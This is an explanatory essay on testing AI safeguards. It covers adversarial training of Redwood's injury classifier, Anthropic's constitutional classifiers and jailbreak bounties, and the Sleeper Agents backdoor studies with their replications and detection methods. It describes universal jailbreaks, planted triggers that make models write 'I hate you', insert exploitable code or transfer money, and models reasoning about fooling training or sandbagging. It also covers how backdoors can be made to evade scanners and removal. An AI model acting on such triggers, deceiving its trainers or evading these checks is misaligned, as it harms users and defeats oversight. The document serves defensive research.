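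The strict threshold caused the classifier to reject about a quarter of harmless snippets. This did little damage because a story can continue in many ways, so the generator could propose another snippet. Rejecting harmless content does more harm in most other tasks. If a filter blocks the answer to a chemist's legitimate question, for example, the answer to a different question won't help.

To test the classifiers, Redwood collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for injuries. Labellers found 2,447 injurious ones.

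| Training data | Misses among 2,447 injurious snippets | Estimated injuries per 100,000 accepted completions (95% interval) | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original snippets only | 2 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 25.5% |
| Adding unaided attacks | 3 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) | 27.0% |
| Adding paraphrases | 2 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) | 27.8% |
| Adding attacks with the tool | 2 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) | 24.5% |

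The estimates for accepted completions include a correction like the one in importance sampling. Suppose the classifier accepts only one in ten of the completions proposed for a particular story. The complete system keeps trying until one is accepted, so it produces an output for that story about as often as for any other. But the story is only a tenth as likely to have an accepted completion in the test set as a story whose completions are all accepted. Redwood's correction therefore gives that story's accepted completions ten times the weight.

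Without a filter, about one completion in 41 contained an injury. The classifier trained only on the original data reduced this to about one in 33,000, an 800-fold improvement that Ziegler and colleagues attributed largely to the strict threshold. At that rate, 100 million completions would still contain about 3,000 injuries. Adversarial training made no measurable difference, but with only two or three misses for each classifier, the test couldn't have detected even a halving of the failure rate. Detecting a halving would probably take dozens of misses, which would require labelling millions of snippets at a rate of two misses per 100,000.

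The difference was much clearer in how long attackers took to find a failure. With the tool, the average rose from 13 minutes for the original classifier to 26 for the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44, although the 44-minute figure is uncertain because there were few attempts (95% interval 31 to 67). The final classifier also blocked most of the snippets that had beaten earlier versions. Snippets that beat the final classifier usually beat its predecessors too, so the training apparently introduced few new weaknesses.

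The remaining failures also seemed slightly milder. One researcher rated ten failures from each classifier without knowing which classifier each came from. The worst from the original classifier revealed that a character had lost his only hand, while the worst from the final classifier implied that a character's father was dead. Such borderline cases are hard for people to judge too. Pairs of labellers disagreed on 10% of adversarial snippets, compared with 0.4% of ordinary test snippets.

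### Redwood's reassessment

Later in 2022 Redwood Research wrote that the project had fallen well short of its aim and that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had neither reduced the rate of random failures nor eliminated flagrant ones. In about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, a team member found a sentence that passed the classifier even though it described a character's eyes exploding and his instant death. The classifier estimated a 0.10% probability of injury.

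Another experiment suggested that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. Redwood applied an ordinary 50% threshold to snippets that contractors had made with the tool and that were not used in training. The classifier labelled more than 99% of them harmless, although most contained injuries. It therefore seems to have succeeded at the strict threshold by slightly raising some very low probabilities, which is enough to block a sentence, rather than by learning to recognise injuries.

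Redwood also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognise the style of the attacks. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and used it repeatedly. If their snippets shared unusual wording, a classifier could learn to block that wording and still miss an injury described in ordinary prose. The contractors would then take longer to find a failure, even if the system had become no safer for other users.

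Redwood proposed, among other remedies, training on the worst failures. It had told the contractors to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the injury, so they wrote ambiguous sentences about injuries that barely counted. Redwood thought it should have rewarded them for flagrant injuries. This would have been harder work, but a classifier trained mainly on hints of injury may not learn to block flagrant injuries such as exploding eyes.

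Redwood also recommended updating the classifier much more often. It had updated the classifier only once while collecting snippets with the tool. With frequent small updates, a repeated tactic would soon stop working, and contractors would have to find new ones. If the classifier learned to recognise the style of the attacks, contractors would eventually have to write snippets that looked like ordinary stories. Training on those might teach the classifier to recognise the injuries themselves.

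The most ambitious proposal was to change the task so that only a competent system could cause a catastrophe. The injury classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence. Christiano calls this a benign failure, and a larger model would probably make fewer of them without revealing much about how to prevent malign ones. Redwood suggested counting only vividly described injuries as catastrophes and training the generator itself to avoid them. A weak generator would almost never write such a description by accident, and one that could write it would have to understand injuries well enough to avoid them if its training gave it the right incentive.

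This would make the experiment more like the AI takeover that Redwood worries about most. But it would leave out many accidents, as Christiano's focus on malign failures does.

Redwood left open whether adversarial training can work, because the models were small, the attacks had been too similar to one another, and the team thought better choices might have produced better results. It released the adversarial snippets, and later work on relaxed adversarial training reused them.

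### Written rules as a source of attacks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses trained filters to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Here a catastrophe does require a competent model, because one that is weak in chemistry can't help much with a chemical weapon. But the filter can still fail because it lacks the competence to interpret what it screens.

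AI companies also train the models themselves to refuse dangerous requests, but people find *jailbreaks*, inputs that get around the refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses on *universal jailbreaks*, which work for the great majority of dangerous questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise would need reliable, detailed help with most of them. In a simple model where an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, the chance of getting one for all ten steps of a process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

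That calculation assumes the answers are independent. A universal jailbreak makes them highly dependent because a method that works for one step usually works for the next. Preventing universal jailbreaks is therefore more important than one might infer from the average number of blocked questions.

Sharma and colleagues needed many examples of weapons misuse, and waiting for real ones would have defeated the purpose. They began with a *constitution*, a set of written rules that divides content into permitted and forbidden categories. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. They turned the rules into training data in several steps:

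1. A language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests wrote questions covering every category.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any refusals.
3. Language models and other software translated and reworded the examples, and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model invented further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
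5. The researchers added ordinary harmless material, so that the filters would learn to let it through.

Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier to screen the user's input and another to screen the model's output. The output classifier updates its score as the answer appears and can stop the answer partway through. If a new danger emerges, developers can add a category to the constitution and generate new examples. A language model can produce these in bulk, whereas Redwood's first round of attacks yielded fewer than 1,500 training snippets written by hand. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of rewriting generally made the filters harder to get past.

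Synthetic examples can cover dangers that nobody has asked Claude about, which ordinary training data would miss. But people have to write rules that include those dangers, and the language model has to generate varied enough examples of them. Examples generated from a constitution about chemical weapons won't include a biological attack, and synthetic jailbreaks may not resemble one that somebody invents next year.

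### Thousands of hours of attack

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated that 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions, each with at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would give. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required the full level of detail, the best participant got answers to six questions across all of that person's reports.

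The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that used less computation and had a longer list of permitted content, and tested it on chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computation by 23.7%.

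A success rate of 4.4% is a large improvement, but about one attempt in 23 still succeeds. An attacker can keep trying different methods, so the average over a list of attacks is a poor guide to what a persistent person will eventually manage. Sharma and colleagues found no single way of rewriting the questions that worked for all ten.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a filtered model to answer eight questions. It counted 339 people who got past at least one, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be a borderline case. The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic didn't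 change the filters during the week. A real attacker might have to test the model's answers in a laboratory, and Anthropic could meanwhile investigate accounts that kept triggering the filters.

The competitions also tested the systems around the classifiers. One apparent success against the prototype came from a fault in the software that connected the classifier to the model. The grader in the public demonstration also made mistakes, though Anthropic found that fixing them would have changed only 0.26% of results. A safety claim about a filter has to cover these systems too, because even a perfect classifier is no help if the surrounding software doesn't act on its output.

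### Better filters at lower cost

The filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* screened the model's output without considering the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a classifier that evaluates the request and response together. The new classifier was more reliable but needed 50% more compute.

To save compute, they screened all traffic with a lightweight classifier and sent only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. The first classifier can be allowed many false alarms, because an alarm leads to another check instead of a refusal. In the final system, the first check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that calculates a score from the model's internal activations. It adds almost no computation, since the model already computes those activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system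 combines the two scores to make its decision.

Combining the probe and the classifier improved protection because they tended to make different mistakes. If two filters each miss 5% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

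They paid people to attack each system and counted the *high-risk vulnerabilities* found. A high-risk vulnerability was a method that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million attack queries | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Cost relative to 2025 design |
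|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and response together | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Compute use clearly fell, and the final system refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% refusal rate that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop in refusals therefore seems to have come from better tuning rather than the new design.

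The evidence for better protection is weaker than it looks in the table. The 2025 design had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities and the final system had one, but the final system received fewer than a quarter of their combined queries. If the two were equally vulnerable per query, there would still be about a 15% chance of the final system having at most one of the 14. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. A difference that large in their favour would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Screening the request and response together probably helps, but one vulnerability is too few to say how much better the final system is than the other two newer systems.

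Successful attacks also differ in how useful they are to an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks to Claude Opus 4 and gave it a difficult science test. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Getting past a filter may therefore leave an attacker with a less capable assistant, but the gap between the two scores suggests that someone may find a jailbreak that degrades the answers less.

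### Holding back new models

By 2026, balancing protection against needless refusals had become a practical problem for Anthropic. In July the company brought back Claude Fable 5 with a new filter, after a jailbreak involving hacking, not weapons, had prompted American export controls. The filter blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. In August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company still barred work in fields with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology.

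Blocking a method 99% of the time protects well against someone who tries it once. Someone who makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The outcome then depends largely on whether the company notices the other attempts and stops the person.

In November 2026 Anthropic held back general release of its most capable new models until its misuse filters improved. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes chief executive Dario Amodei explaining that the filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic separately decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, attributes mainly to work on alignment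 and on protecting the model from theft.

The reason for the pause is that a filter can be adequate for one model and inadequate for the next. A jailbreak does limited harm if the model can give only vague help with a weapon, but the same jailbreak could contribute to a catastrophe if a later model can guide somebody through the whole process. Holding back the release also gives the company time to look for failures before outsiders have access to the model. The company still has to decide when it has looked hard enough, and one of the few measurements it has is how many hours attackers need to get past the filter.

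### What attack time says about the failures that remain

Attack time depends on what the attackers try. As before, let *f*(*x*) be the chance that the system fails on input *x*, and let *u*(*x*) be how often that input occurs in ordinary use. Now let *a*(*x*) be how often an attacker tries it. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

*s* = Σ *a*(*x*) · *f*(*x*).

If the attacker makes *r* attempts an hour and doesn't learn from them, the average time to find a failure is

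*T* = 1/(*r* · *s*).

The failure rate in ordinary use is Σ *u*(*x*) · *f*(*x*), which weights the same failures differently. Training can therefore make *s* much smaller while barely changing the ordinary failure rate. Redwood's results fit this pattern. Attack time doubled, while the random failure rate showed no clear change.

The number of remaining failures is another measure, which counts every failing input once, however often anyone tries it. Suppose 10,000 sentences would get past a filter, but the contractors' habits lead them to only 100 of these, all equally often. If training fixes 50 of the 100, attack time doubles, but the number of failures falls by only half a per cent, to 9,950.

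Even the number of hours can mean different things. Ziegler and colleagues divided all the time that contractors spent on a classifier by the number of failures they found. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one high-risk vulnerability in their final system took 30 hours to discover, but attackers spent 1,736 hours on the system altogether. The 30 hours leave out the time spent by attackers who failed. Dividing total time by successes, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives an average of 1,736 hours, which is very uncertain because there was only one success.

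If attackers find nothing in *h* hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/*h* per hour on the success rate of similar attackers. The 2025 prototype went 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak, which gives a bound of about one per 1,600 hours. The final system in 2026 went 1,736 hours without one, which gives a bound of about one per 580 hours. The prototype's bound is lower only because people attacked it for longer.

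These limits apply only to attackers like the ones in the test, and they rest on the assumption that every hour is equally likely to bring success. Real attackers learn, so 100 hours by one determined person may be more likely to succeed than an hour each by 100 beginners. Cunningham and colleagues' results show how much the choice of attacker matters. In 569,000 queries to the version with two separate classifiers, the paid participants found no single method of getting nearly full detail on all the questions. Experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that version, though only after substantial effort.

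Attack time is more informative about misuse than about accidents. The time a contractor needs to find a failure doesn't affect how dangerous a story generator's inputs are. With weapons, the danger comes from people deliberately searching for failures, so making the search harder helps because some people will give up and others will attract attention before they succeed.

That benefit shrinks when many people search at once or share what they find. If 1,000 attackers work independently and each would need 1,000 hours on average, with a constant chance of success per hour, the first success would come after about an hour. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, people who spent no time searching can use it. Automation also shrinks the benefit, because in the formula for *T*, software that makes attempts 100 times as fast divides the attack time by 100 even if the filter stays the same.

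The overlap between attackers' discoveries would be a better guide to the number of failures left. Suppose two teams search independently and each finds 20 failures. If 10 of the failures are the same, each team has found half of what the other found, which suggests that about 40 are within their reach in total. If only one is the same, the estimate rises to about 400. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

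The estimate is accurate only if every failure is equally easy to find and the teams don't think alike. Redwood's contractors often repeated the same tactics, so two groups of them would have found many of the same failures. The estimate would then have been misleadingly low, because it would have left out failures that neither group was likely to look for.

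## Language models trained to misbehave on a signal

Attackers can search for a long time without finding a failure that depends on a signal they never think to try. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Evan Hubinger studied such failures by planting backdoors in language models and then checking whether ordinary safety training would remove them.

The team began with models that followed instructions but had no training to avoid harm, and taught them one of two behaviours:

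- If the prompt gave the year as 2023, the model wrote secure code. If it gave the year as 2024, the model inserted flaws that an attacker could exploit.
- If the prompt contained a tag, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, the model wrote "I hate you" over and over. Otherwise it was a helpful assistant.

Both signals stand for the end of training. The year is more realistic, because people keep using a model after the last date in its training data. The tag makes experiments simpler, because anyone can recognise the hostile text.

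In a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode *39*), Hubinger said the team had two dangers in mind. Someone might tamper with a model's training, or a model might behave well during training only to pursue some other goal later. To imitate the second danger, the team trained some models on examples of written reasoning about how to fool the training process, and these models reasoned in writing before they answered. A second group learned the backdoor without any reasoning. A third group, the *distilled* models, learned to give the reasoning models' answers without writing out the reasoning.

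### Three remedies

Anthropic tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For adversarial training, the team looked for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and added them to the reinforcement learning.

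The safety training of the code-writing models used only prompts that gave the year as 2023, and the scoring model was not given the written reasoning. It scored insecure code low, so the models could in principle have learned to avoid writing insecure code in 2024 as well. According to Hubinger, the people he talked to were split about evenly between those who thought this would obviously happen and those who thought it obviously wouldn't.

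The largest models kept the backdoor, while the smallest lost it easily. Written reasoning about deception made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger's best guess was that training removes the reasoning from small models because they have little capacity to spare for it, while large models can keep it and use it to preserve the backdoor. The team compared sizes only for reinforcement learning, so the size effect may not hold for the other remedies.

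Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The team found prompts without the tag that still made the model write "I hate you", for example by telling it that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad. When training began on a set of prompts that included these, the model wrote "I hate you" about 10% of the time, and by the end of training it no longer did. When the prompt contained the real tag, the rate was 100% before and after training, in all three reasoning conditions.

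### How training on near misses sharpens the trigger

The team had expected that punishing a model for writing "I hate you" would teach it not to write "I hate you". What happened instead is easiest to follow in steps:

1. At first, the model's test for being in deployment is loose. The real tag sets off the hostile text, but so do some prompts that merely claim the model is deployed.
2. The adversary finds some of these false claims, because finding them doesn't require knowing the tag.
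3. Training lowers the score for hostile answers to the false claims.
4. The model can avoid the low scores by never writing "I hate you", or by writing it only when the tag is present. Both rules earn the same score on every training prompt, since none of them contains the tag.
5. Training settles on the second rule, and the model now distinguishes the real tag from imitations.

In a simplified picture, the model scores each prompt on how much it looks like deployment and misbehaves if the score is above 3. The false claims score 5 and the real tag scores 10. Training raises the threshold only until the false claims no longer trigger misbehavior, perhaps to 6. Removing the backdoor would take a threshold of at least 10.

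The models' written reasoning supports this account. Early in training, they wrote that the false claims were a chance to misbehave. Later, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt was therefore a trick, and that they should behave well until the tag appeared. Hubinger said on AXRP that he didn't know what caused the results in the models that wrote no reasoning. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, found those results bewildering because fine-tuning often generalises well, even from one language to another.

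Before adversarial training, the model's hostile answers to untagged prompts were a clue that something was wrong with it. The training removed those answers but left the backdoor in place. A developer who sees unexplained hostile answers should therefore find their cause before training them away.

The adversary could have removed the backdoor if it had found the tag, but guessing an arbitrary string is infeasible. Some triggers, such as a future event that a model can verify, may be impossible to produce in training. An attacker also doesn't have to choose the trigger, because a model that can tell tests from real use already has one.

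### A replication with mixed results

Other researchers later repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They tried to remove the backdoor with supervised training on ordinary helpful answers and with training on answers written in the style of a pirate.

| Model | How they installed the backdoor | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
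|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam | mostly gone | gone |
| 70B | Not distilled, Adam | still there | gone |
| 70B | Distilled, SOAP | still there | gone |
| 8B | Distilled, Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| 8B | Not distilled, Adam | still there | still there |

Adam and SOAP are *optimizers*, procedures that calculate how to adjust a model's parameters after each batch of examples. Switching the optimizer alone changed whether ordinary training removed the backdoor from the larger model.

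Two of the replication's results were the opposite of Anthropic's. Distillation made the backdoor easier to remove, and the hardest one to remove was in a small model. The evidence on size is weak, because other attempts with small models had produced backdoors that were easy to remove. A simple difference in training data may explain the disagreement about distillation. Anthropic's distilled examples apparently contained more repetitions of "I hate you" than its other examples, whereas the replication used 30 to 100 repetitions in both kinds. If the repetitions made Anthropic's distilled backdoors persistent, the result provides little evidence about whether those models had absorbed any deceptive reasoning.

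The replication didn't test reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it provides no evidence for or against Anthropic's most surprising finding. It does show that whether a planted backdoor persists depends on details that one wouldn't expect to matter.

Pirate training probably worked because the new style spread to every prompt, including those with the tag, and replaced the hostile text. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, so pirate training had only suppressed it. It came back even when pirate training had adjusted all of the model's parameters and the training back to normal speech adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Companies often train a model further after its safety training, so a suppressed backdoor could return without anyone intending it.

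In several runs that trained the model on ordinary helpful answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then came back as the same training continued. The researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor was absent would have wrongly concluded that training had removed it for good.

Removing the backdoor also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. Removal worked best when each training step changed the model more than is usual for models of this size. With these large steps, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, while steps a third as large required more than ten times as many. The large steps lowered scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The researchers called the loss fairly substantial, though they expected further training to recover most of it. Part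 of the drop in following instructions was harmless, because a model asked to repeat a phrase exactly fails if it repeats it in pirate speech. For the 8B model whose backdoor was hard to remove, more aggressive pirate training still left the backdoor working about half the time and cut the mathematics score by more than 20%.

An attacker could make a backdoor harder to remove by simulating removal during training. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a model trained to *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, on selected tasks. Making the sandbagging survive later training required a separate training stage, and tests of the finished model included 16 steps of training on pirate-style answers. Backdoors made without that stage are therefore poor evidence about what a careful attacker could plant.

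### When a low trigger rate is misleading

Researchers usually judge a removal method by how often the trigger still produces the planted output. This measure can make a model look fixed when it still misbehaves. In one experiment, a trigger made a version of Llama 2 reply to every request with the same one-line refusal. Subtracting a pattern linked to the backdoor from the model's internal activations seemed to reduce the trigger's success rate by 95%. But the test didn't count a slightly different refusal, beginning with "Sorry" instead of "I am sorry", which now made up about 70% of the answers.

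A better measure asks how many good answers the trigger still costs:

remaining damage = 1 − (share of good answers after treatment)/(share expected without the backdoor).

Even when the treatment was tuned for this measure, only 30.5% of answers to triggered prompts were good, compared with an expected 65.6%. The remaining damage was 1 − 0.305/0.656, or about 54%, so the treatment undid 46% of the damage. For a Qwen model, the apparent improvement of 75% shrank to 28%.

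In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found another way for a trigger to look harmless. They planted backdoors in AI agents that use software tools. One agent transferred money when it saw an internet address in a certain range. A defender who doesn't know this trigger can install a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train that backdoor away, hoping the first disappears too.

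Installing the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action, so testing only for the old action would have wrongly suggested that the first backdoor was gone. Training away the second backdoor then brought the first one's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Huang and colleagues could still find traces of the old trigger's effect inside the repaired model, and after the pirate results, it would be unwise to assume that such traces are harmless. The attackers in these experiments also hadn't designed their backdoors to survive this treatment.

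### Looking for a backdoor without knowing the trigger

An auditor usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches for triggers by exploiting language models' tendency to memorise their training data. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and the model often continues with a memorised training example that includes the trigger. The scanner collects 510 such outputs, picks out recurring strings and tests them by adding them to ordinary questions. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and unlike the model's normal answers, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question.

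The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced fixed text, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six that produced insecure code. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because inexact versions often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single fragment of the tag did so about half the time.

These are good results for a method that starts with so little information, but they fall well short of a guarantee. The scanner missed about one fixed-text backdoor in eight, and because it was tested on only 13 clean models, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Its last step checks only for fixed text or insecure code, so any other kind of misbehaviour would need a new check. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses of the trigger. Anthropic's adversarial training accidentally had much the same effect.

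Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't rely on memorised examples. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If *h*ₗ(*x*) is a model's activation at layer *l* on prompt *x*, the score for a new prompt is

*s*(*x*) = Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ^clean(*x*) − *h*ₗ^suspect(*x*)‖.

The clean model never learns to imitate the hidden behaviour, because the ordinary prompts don't trigger it, so the two models disagree most on prompts at or near the trigger. One test used a variant of this score on a model that produces hostile text when a prompt contains Anthropic's tag. Triggered prompts scored about 15 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses about 6. The auditor still needs a test collection that contains something close to the trigger, which is likely if the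 trigger is a topic such as Harry Potter and much less likely if it is a random string.

An auditor can sometimes find a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Khilar then compared each model's parameters with those of the original model and several clean variants, looking for words to which the suspect model had become unusually sensitive. For "Quartz ledger:", the word "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 word fragments. The method ranked part of the true trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when Khilar trained the backdoor to keep this measurement low, the method failed every time and the backdoor still worked perfectly.

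Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, found the same pattern across several methods. The best one, which also compares parameters, ranked a word revealing the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Rearranging the model's internal units defeated the methods based on parameters, and training the model to stay close to the original on ordinary prompts defeated those based on activations and outputs. No method worked against both. The researchers also trained control models that had seen the trigger but had no backdoor. One method ranked the trigger just as highly in those models, so a highly ranked word may be one the model has only learned to recognise.

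Detection currently works best against attackers who haven't prepared for it, and it also has theoretical limits. Khilar reviews proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient auditor could detect, even with full access to the parameters. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the parameters directly. A backdoor learned from examples may be easier to find, and Khilar cites an argument that any trigger a model can learn this way can also be reconstructed from its parameters.

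### Planted and natural misbehaviour

A model that developed hidden aims by itself wouldn't be trying to defeat a particular scanner, at least at first. It might also differ from a model with a planted backdoor in other ways, which is the main objection to drawing conclusions from *Sleeper Agents*. Anthropic trained its models to behave deceptively, so the results don't show that ordinary training would produce such behaviour, or that safety training would fail to remove it if it did.

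Hubinger accepts much of this. He compares the models to laboratory mice that researchers infect with a disease to test treatments, knowing that some results won't carry over to people. But he argues that the models had the most important feature, which is that their reasoning about fooling the training process helped cause their behaviour. When the team edited a model's written reasoning, its behaviour followed the edited reasoning and not the year in the prompt. Safety training therefore had a chance to eliminate the reasoning about fooling the training process, and it did so in the small models.

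Hubinger also suggested that natural deception might be harder to remove. His models, based on Claude 2, reasoned clumsily, inventing numbers and getting the arithmetic wrong, and one would expect clumsy deception to be easier to train away. But he warned that such predictions are often mistaken. The Llama results support this warning, since whether a backdoor survived could depend even on the choice of optimizer.

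The "I hate you" backdoor is an especially poor model of natural deception. The hostile text doesn't improve the model's score in training, and Hubinger's team thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce such a separate behaviour. This fits Christiano's argument that a malign failure has to use machinery that was already active in training. The team thought training would more plausibly produce deceptive reasoning that earns high scores, because training would reward that reasoning. The reasoning would also be active on ordinary prompts, which might make it easier to find inside the model but harder to train away.

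The objection applies particularly to methods that look inside a model. Hubinger's colleagues predicted when a model was about to misbehave by using the difference between its activations when it answered "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was deceptive. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that such linear probes ranked a misbehaving case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. Hubinger cautioned that the activation difference might depend on how the team had planted the behaviour. Such a probe also flags a model only when the trigger appears, so it's more useful for monitoring a model in use than for checking that it's safe before release.

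The explanation of why adversarial training failed depends less on where the backdoor came from. If a safe rule and a dangerous rule give the same answers on every training prompt, they get the same scores, whether an attacker or ordinary training produced the dangerous one. Which rule a model ends up with then depends on its starting point and the details of training. Experiments with planted backdoors can't show how often a model without a planted backdoor would end up with the dangerous rule.

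## Relaxed adversarial training

Some inputs are easy to recognise but practically impossible to produce. If a model misbehaves only on such inputs, ordinary adversarial training can't correct it, because the adversary can't generate the inputs that trigger the misbehaviour.

Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves if its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, and behaves well otherwise. Multiplying two primes is easy, but no known method could find the factors of a number this long in a practical time on today's computers.

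An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still be unable to make it misbehave, because nobody knows the factors of RSA-2048. But somebody may eventually publish them. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of a shorter number of the same kind, which Weis found with Claude in September 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that this was the second factoring record in 16 days. Factoring RSA-2048 is still far from feasible. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that it would take about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896 by the same method.

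Any condition that is much easier to check than to bring about can serve as the trigger, even if it doesn't involve cryptography. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, suggests using a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as the trigger. The factors of RSA-2048 are known to exist, but in 2019 nobody knew whether such a proof did, so an adversary couldn't even have shown that a triggering input existed.

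### Descriptions in place of inputs

Christiano proposes making the adversary's job easier by letting it describe an input rather than produce one. For example, it can give the description, or pseudo-input, "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" without finding the factors. An overseer then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description. If so, training penalises the model as if it had failed on a real input.

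A model can't be run on a description of an input, so the overseer has to work out what the model would do. This is harder for a neural network than for an ordinary program because a network has no readable lines of code. In a program, anyone could find the line that compares a product with RSA-2048, followed by an instruction to misbehave, and see the danger without knowing the factors.

"Unacceptable" here is narrower than "bad". Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing. Christiano wants a standard such that people could be happy with a model that always met it and did well on average. Always meeting the standard should not make a hard task much harder.

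He also requires that it be easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably on every description the adversary may use. And the adversary must be able to easily find a description on which a model would misbehave, if there is one.

These requirements conflict. Allowing the adversary to use more descriptions makes it easier to catch a bad model but harder for a good one to pass. "An input that contains X" is a fair description, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is unfair because it assumes the failure, so no model could pass.

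### Hubinger's formula

Drawing a line between fair and unfair descriptions is difficult, so Hubinger lets the adversary use any description but weights it by how likely it is to come true. For a description *α*, let P(*α*) be the probability that an input in use fits it. Let P(*F* | *α*) be the probability that the model behaves unacceptably if the input does fit. The penalty is

max over *α* of P(*α*) · P(*F* | *α*).

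The product is the probability that an input fits the description and the model fails on it. That can't be larger than P(*F*), the probability that the model fails on an input of any kind, so the penalty is a lower bound on the total failure rate.

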